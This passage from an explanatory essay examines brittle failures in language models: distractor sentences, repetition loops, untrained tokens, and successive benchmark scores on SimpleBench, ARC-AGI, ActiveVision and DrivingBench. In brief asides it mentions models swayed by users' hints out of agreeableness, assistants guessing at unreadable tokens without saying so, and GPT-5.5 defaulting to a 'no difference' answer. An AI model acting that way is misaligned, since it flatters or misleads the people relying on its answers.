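The paper's own example doesn't show the question about 175 drawing the model towards that answer, although a model trained to agree with users might well be swayed by such a suggestion. In the puzzle, Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. The paper reports that the question changed the model's answer from 171.43 to 160, and it presents 160 as the mistake. But 160 is correct, because if Bob weighs 160 pounds and Jim 40, then 160 − 120 = 40, which is a quarter of Bob's weight.

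Added sentences also made replies longer. 16.2 percent of R1's replies and 9.9 percent of o1's were more than twice as long as they were without the added sentences. Some of this could be ordinary variation in how much a reasoning model writes each time. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLMs*, telling models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors but didn't remove them, and models with extra training on the known sentences still failed on new ones.

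Earlier results are better evidence about the cause. The irrelevant statements that Mirzadeh's team added to school problems also misled a pretrained Mistral model, so a model can have this weakness without post-training. A model trained on exercises in which nearly every number matters will tend to use every number, and a model trained to please may give extra weight to a user's hint. A random fact about cats contains neither a useful number nor a hint, which may be why it had so little effect.

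### When a model can't stop repeating

Models sometimes produce nonsense because they continue a pattern too closely. Ari Holtzman and colleagues described in 2019 how a model can get stuck repeating the same sentence if a program always picks the most probable continuation. Each repetition makes another more likely, because a sentence that has already appeared three times in a text is often part of a refrain or a list.

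Suppose, with invented numbers, that after several repetitions the chance of another one is 95 percent. A program that samples from the model's probabilities will leave the loop after about 20 more sentences on average, since

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.95} = 20$$

but a program that always takes the most probable option will never leave it. Next-token prediction is a convincing cause here, together with the rule for choosing tokens. Changing only that rule can end the loop, even though the model stays the same.

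Yona, Shumailov and colleagues studied a failure that looks like the opposite in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025). When a prompt repeats one word hundreds or thousands of times, a model may stop repeating it and write about something else. After a long run of "poem", LLaMA-1 began to describe the United States in the 19th century, then got stuck in a loop about how the country "was growing rapidly".

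The cause lies in attention, the part of the network that gathers information from earlier tokens. For each token, it takes a weighted average of what the tokens so far contribute, with weights that add up to 1:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

If the text is one word repeated, every $v_j$ is the same, so the average is the same whether there is one copy or a thousand. Position doesn't change the average, because in these models it affects the weights but not the contributions. A few different words at the start do change it, but their share shrinks as the run grows. If ten words came before 1,000 copies and all had equal weight, those ten would have about 1 percent of the total. In the first layer, the average for a late copy is therefore almost the same as if that word were the first in the text.

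The later layers of language models attend heavily to the first token, which seems to give the model a harmless place to put attention it doesn't need. Yona's team found that one or two units in an early layer trigger this by adding very large values to the first token. When one word is repeated many times, the same units also respond to the copies, so the model treats hundreds of them as if each were the first token.

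The number of copies needed varied from about 450 in LLaMA-1 to 4,000 in Llama 3, and some words didn't have this effect at all. To test the explanation, the researchers changed the model so that the unit could no longer respond to later tokens. The model went back to repeating the word, and its scores on five standard tests changed by less than two points. Because the change was so narrow, this is strong evidence that the researchers had found the cause.

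Next-token prediction is at most an indirect cause of this failure. Models learn to treat the first token specially because it helps with ordinary text, which rarely contains the same word a thousand times, so little in training corrects the side effect. But the average that hides the number of copies is part of the architecture, and another training objective wouldn't change it. A tendency to comply doesn't explain the failure either. It occurred in pretrained versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 as well as in assistants from Meta and Mistral, and none of them did what the prompt called for.

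### Tokens that training left out

In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that GPT-3 couldn't repeat certain strings, such as the Reddit username SolidGoldMagikarp. When they asked it to repeat that username, it answered "distribute".

Developers choose a model's tokens before they train it, based on which strings are common in a sample of text. A username that appears thousands of times in the sample can become a single token. If the developers then leave those pages out of the training text, the token almost never appears in training. Each token has its own list of numbers, which starts out random and which training adjusts based on the contexts where the token appears. Without those contexts, the list stays close to random, and the model's later layers receive an input they have never learned to interpret.

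Sander Land and Max Bartolo showed in 2024 that GPT-3 wasn't the only model with this problem. They searched many models for tokens whose weights had barely changed during training, then tested those tokens by asking the models to repeat them. Developers can use the same method to find such tokens, then either remove them from the vocabulary or train the model on text that contains them. Because each model family has its own vocabulary, a string that causes errors in one may be harmless in another.

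This failure also comes from the training text, but it's nearly the reverse of the failure on edited riddles. A model misses the changed word in an edited riddle because the original appeared so often in its training text. With an untrained token, the model has no familiar answer to fall back on and can't process the question properly. Any method that learns a separate list of numbers for each token would leave the same gap, whatever it trained the model to predict. Post-training for agreeable answers wouldn't create the gap, but it might lead an assistant to guess at a word it can't process instead of saying so.

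## The same tests on successive models

Once somebody finds an untrained token, developers can eliminate the failure it causes by removing it. Other brittle failures may become rarer in a new model because it reasons better, or because its developers trained it on the questions the previous model got wrong. Scores on a published test show how fast these failures are disappearing, but can't distinguish between the two causes.

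### Trick questions and puzzle games

SimpleBench is a test of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, some of them trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each question has six options, and each model answers every question five times. The older scores in the table come from a leaderboard in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*.

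| Model | Date | SimpleBench (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 17.8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 version | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 83.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6 |
| Nine people | | 83.7 |

The two September scores are less certain than the rest. They come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company that says it couldn't recheck the original source. The page's score for Fable 5 does match the benchmark's own published score.

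Guessing would get one question in six right, or 16.7 percent, so GPT-4o did about as well as chance. The smaller GPT-4o mini got 10.7 percent, which suggests that it fell for the tempting wrong answers. Scores didn't rise with every release, since GPT-5 got 56.7 percent and GPT-5.1 got 53.2 percent, both on their "high" setting.

The best models now score about as well as people on this test, but too few people took it to show whether models or people are ahead. According to Tabbit, nine people answered 25 questions each, and chance could easily move a score based on 225 answers by five points. All nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics.

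The ARC-AGI tests, from the ARC Prize Foundation, use visual puzzles that most people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of a pattern and must apply it to a new case. A spring 2025 forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, lists scores of 3.0 percent for o3 and 60 percent for the average person. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

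People sometimes compare such scores with a human score of 100 percent. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that this figure means at least two people solved at least part of each task, out of an average of nine or ten who tried it. It doesn't mean that any one person solved every task.

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games with no preparation, while the best model scored 0.37 percent. The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For a level that a person completes in h actions and a model in a,

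$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 percent, and one that takes four times as many scores 6.25 percent. A model can therefore finish its games and still score low because it was slow, and a moderate gain in efficiency can look like a much larger improvement.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard test software (%) |
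|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |

Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The last score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, six months after the first. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize also changed the human baseline at some point, from the second-best player on each game to a more typical one. That makes high scores easier to get, but not nearly enough to explain this rise. If a typical player takes 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best one, the change multiplies a low score by $1.5^2 = 2.25$, which would turn 0.37 percent into about 0.8 percent.

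### What the test software leaves out

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same games with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses features of OpenAI's own service to keep the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories so that they still fit in its context window.

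The same features had already helped GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 38.3 percent with the features and 7.8 percent without them. That would be nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold rise, so the two scores probably don't come from the same runs. François Chollet, who created the tests, accepted general settings that any customer can use but ruled out software made specially for the games.

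Some of the models' trouble with ARC-AGI-3 therefore came from having to work out the game again after every move. A person with no memory of the previous move would struggle too, so this isn't a brittle failure in the usual sense. The choice of software also affects comparisons over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, although the two models had used different software. On the standard software, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still remarkable for about two months.

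### Telling a patch from a general gain

If a company trains a model on the car-wash question and the right answer, the model will pass that question but may still tell someone to walk to the tyre shop. This is a patch, whereas a general gain would also help with questions that nobody had published when the company trained the model.

Testers can check for a patch by writing fresh variants, new questions that need the same reasoning. They should give both sets of questions to the old model as well as the new one, in case the fresh variants are simply harder. If P is the score on the published questions and F the score on the fresh ones, the part of the gain that doesn't carry over is

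$$(P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}}) - (F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}})$$

For example, an old model might score 30 percent on both the published and the fresh questions. If the new model scores 90 percent on the published questions and 40 percent on the fresh ones, 50 points of its 60-point gain on the published questions did not carry over to the fresh ones. If it scores 90 percent on both, it has learned something that carries over to new questions.

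A good score on fresh variants is stronger evidence of learning when the variants differ more from the training puzzles. A model trained on thousands of errands involving cars might do well on a new one about a boat and still miss an unstated condition in a recipe. It might also have learned to recommend driving every time, so the fresh set should include trips that don't need a car, like the one to buy a gift card. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the Alice problem soon after publication but did badly on a version with both Alice and Bob, which is a typical sign of a patch.

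Claude Opus 5 is the best recent case. Its official ARC-AGI-3 score comes from games outside the 25 public ones, so remembering the public games wouldn't have been enough. But Anthropic developed it after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. ARC Prize credits the higher score to better logical reasoning. The Decoder reports results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, level with Fable 5, though it had beaten Anthropic's Fable models by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3. It also improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on the public test.

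The two gains are hard to compare because squaring the efficiency stretches differences on ARC-AGI-3, so individual games are more informative. In a Witness puzzle built from common game mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre. One game is little evidence, but a model that had only become better at reasoning shouldn't have done worse on the unfamiliar game.

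A repair can work on one task without carrying over to another. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 was given software that people had written for one of the ARC-AGI-3 games. It scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

### New versions of the old failures

The impossible requests that Wu and colleagues wrote for SaliTrap are the closest thing to a fresh test of everyday questions across model generations. Claude Opus 4.7 declined about ten percentage points more of them than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 about four points more than GPT-5.4. The models can't have memorised the requests, because the team wrote them for the test, so at least the Claude gain looks real. The GPT gain is small enough that chance could account for much of it, since up to five requests can be versions of one scenario.

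GPT-5.5 and Claude improved on different kinds of requests. GPT-5.5 improved by 16 points on requests where a tool lacks something it needs, such as the slotted spoon full of water, but by only one point on those that confuse the order of events or break an institution's rules. Claude improved most on those last two kinds and by only three points on the tool requests.

Newer models weren't always better. DeepSeek V4 Pro declined the requests about nine percentage points less often than R1, the company's model from January 2025, though it did slightly better than R1 on the matched pairs of everyday questions. A company's later model can therefore get better at noticing one kind of unstated condition and worse at objecting to another.

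Newer models have not steadily improved on the original car-wash question either. In an Opper poll held after the original test, Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive, but GPT-5.5 still chose to walk. Opper also published a debate in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both suggested walking before all five participants settled on driving. Opus 4.7 proposed walking there, having the car washed and driving it home. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had been right every time in Wunderlich's test. The poll and debate results are single answers, but they count against the idea that companies patch every question that goes viral.

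There is less evidence on edited riddles. Fascendini and colleagues published their study in June 2026, before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out, so it can't show whether those models still answer as if there were a trick when there isn't one.

Instructions can act as patches too. Li and colleagues argue that a prompt can't repair a hidden-constraint failure, because the model already holds the condition and fails to use it. On that view, a better answer after "list the preconditions first" is a poor guide to what the model will do without the instruction. Their evidence for this explanation was good in one of the two models whose internals they examined and weak in the other.

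### Thinking mode on and off

Most newer models also think for longer, so comparing generations mixes the effect of longer thinking with that of other changes to the model. Testing one model with thinking switched on and off isolates the effect of thinking.

| Test | Model | Thinking off (% correct) | Thinking on (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.9 | 46.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Qwen3-1.7B | 24.7 | 31.6 |
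| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's features on | GPT-6 Astra | 96.7 | 99.9 |
| ActiveVision (picture puzzles) | GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 10.6 |

On SimpleBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.5 points higher with thinking than without, a difference of about three questions. The standard SimpleBench prompt tells models to think step by step, so Claude wrote out steps in both conditions. The comparison therefore only shows that trained thinking added little to the step-by-step reasoning the prompt already asked for. Claude Fable 5, released about 16 months later, scored 35 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet did with thinking.

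The Astra result has a similar complication. TNW notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning effort set to "none" than it did at maximum effort on the standard software. For these games, keeping a record mattered more than thinking before each move. But a game takes many moves, so anything Astra wrote during it could still have served as thinking.

The average can hide answers that thinking spoils. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) followed individual questions in the small Qwen model. With thinking on, 12.3 percent of all answers changed from wrong to right and 5.4 percent from right to wrong. The model had been right on 24.7 percent without thinking, so thinking lost it

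$$\frac{5.4}{24.7} \approx 22\%$$

of the answers it already had. Some of these would probably have changed on a second run in the same mode.

Thinking also did little for two failures that depend on surface form. *SyntaxBench* (2026) gave models letter-level tasks like the "strawberry" question. Gemma4-31B was close to perfect on four tasks and did equally well with and without thinking. When the prompt included one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking, scoring 89.9 percent. The paper suggests that thinking makes the answer's format vary more, in which case some of the lost points may be for formatting rather than spelling.

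*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models judge sources. Three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B gave almost the same weight to sources with impossible statistics as to sources with valid ones, and thinking didn't change this for any of them. The models evidently responded to the presence of numbers without checking them. This resembles the brittle failures in earlier sections, and it suggests that extra thinking can help only if a model first doubts something.

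These comparisons agree with the results on trivialised puzzles, where a newer model sometimes did much better but thinking alone didn't reliably fix the failures. They don't show that training for reasoning is useless, because a model with thinking switched off keeps its weights from reinforcement learning and may still benefit from that training. But more capable reasoning models were still biased towards likely text, as o1's results on ciphers showed.

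### Where people are still far ahead

The last row of the table comes from a test on which models do very badly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a set of 17 kinds of picture puzzle that a person can't solve at a glance. In one, you follow a rope through its crossings and read the labels along it. In another, you count the patches of cloth that match a given outline. A program drew the puzzles with random shapes and positions, so a short description of a picture isn't enough to answer the question. An image generator then made the drawings look like photographs.

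Three people averaged 96.1 percent on 85 puzzles and took about half a minute per puzzle. The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine right. Three successive Claude models, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, got four, two and three right, so the newer versions showed no visible improvement.

More thinking hardly helped. At its lowest effort, GPT-5.5 got two puzzles right, the same number as when the team left the picture out. At its highest effort, it got seven more right but cost nearly a hundred times as much. When models had to trace a path, they usually lost it within the first step or two, so these failures don't come from errors building up over many steps, as they do in a long Tower of Hanoi solution. The models also undercounted objects, and they missed a larger share when there were more to count.

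On two tasks that involve finding the differences between pictures, GPT-5.5 missed 73 percent of the real differences at its lowest effort setting. At its highest setting, it missed all of them and reported no false ones. It had apparently defaulted to "no difference" as a safe answer.

The models did better when they could write and run their own image-processing programs. With these programs, Fable 5 solved 50.6 percent, twice as many as the earlier Opus 4.8. But the programs often misidentified shadows or textures as objects, and the models didn't detect mistakes that a person would have seen at once in the marked-up picture.

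ActiveVision tests vision, so it is better evidence that models' abilities are uneven than that next-token prediction causes their weaknesses. A model that can't follow a rope through a photograph may have poor vision for reasons unrelated to which text is familiar to it.

In a September 2026 test, *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) gave four models camera pictures from a real Toyota Corolla and control of its steering and speed on a slow course marked with cones. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 never got past the halfway point in up to three attempts each. The car could keep moving while a model was thinking, so long reasoning had a drawback that it doesn't have in a written test. Astra's success also shows how quickly such gaps can start to close.

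### Passing faults or moving ones

One reading of this record is that brittle failures are temporary, and that each generation of models largely overcomes them. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3 to 90 percent in about 15 months, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 to 62.7 percent in six. Models have also caught up with people on SimpleBench, which was designed to be easy for people and hard for models.

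The other reading is that each repair moves the failure elsewhere. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) suggest that this happens because models improve fastest where training data and tests are plentiful, and stay unreliable at things people do without leaving a written trace, such as noticing that a plan isn't working. In their example, coding models wrote a polished chess-practice program but filled it with impossible positions, although the program already included software that could have checked them. They say that companies may fix this example but that their general point would still stand.

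That makes the theory hard to refute with examples, but the paper does list areas where it predicts weakness, and those predictions have had mixed success. The list includes social and common-sense reasoning, but on SimpleBench, which covers both, the best models now match the nine human participants. The paper also borrows a classification that lists visual perception as an ability AI has mastered and visual attention as one where it has made partial progress, but a score of 10% on ActiveVision fits neither rating well.

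Mineault and colleagues also looked at how success falls as software tasks get longer. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, the longest task it could complete 80 percent of the time would be 0.32 times as long as the longest it could complete half the time:

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The ratio has been about 0.2 for every leading model from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, compared with 0.04 for people. They conclude that newer models make fewer errors per step but haven't learned to recover from errors as people do. For easy questions, though, fewer errors may be enough. Between those two models, the 50 percent length rose from four minutes to 16 hours. Because the ratio held steady, the 80 percent length also rose, from under a minute to about three hours. Models have therefore become much more reliable on short software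 tasks, even if their pattern of failure on long ones is the same.

Results from new tests will tend to support the second reading whether or not it is true. Nobody publishes a test that every model passes, so researchers look for something current models get wrong. Models therefore score low on each new test at first, even if such failures have become rare. To find out whether they have, testers could give similar groups of people the same number of hours each year to write easy questions that the latest model fails, then count how many they find.
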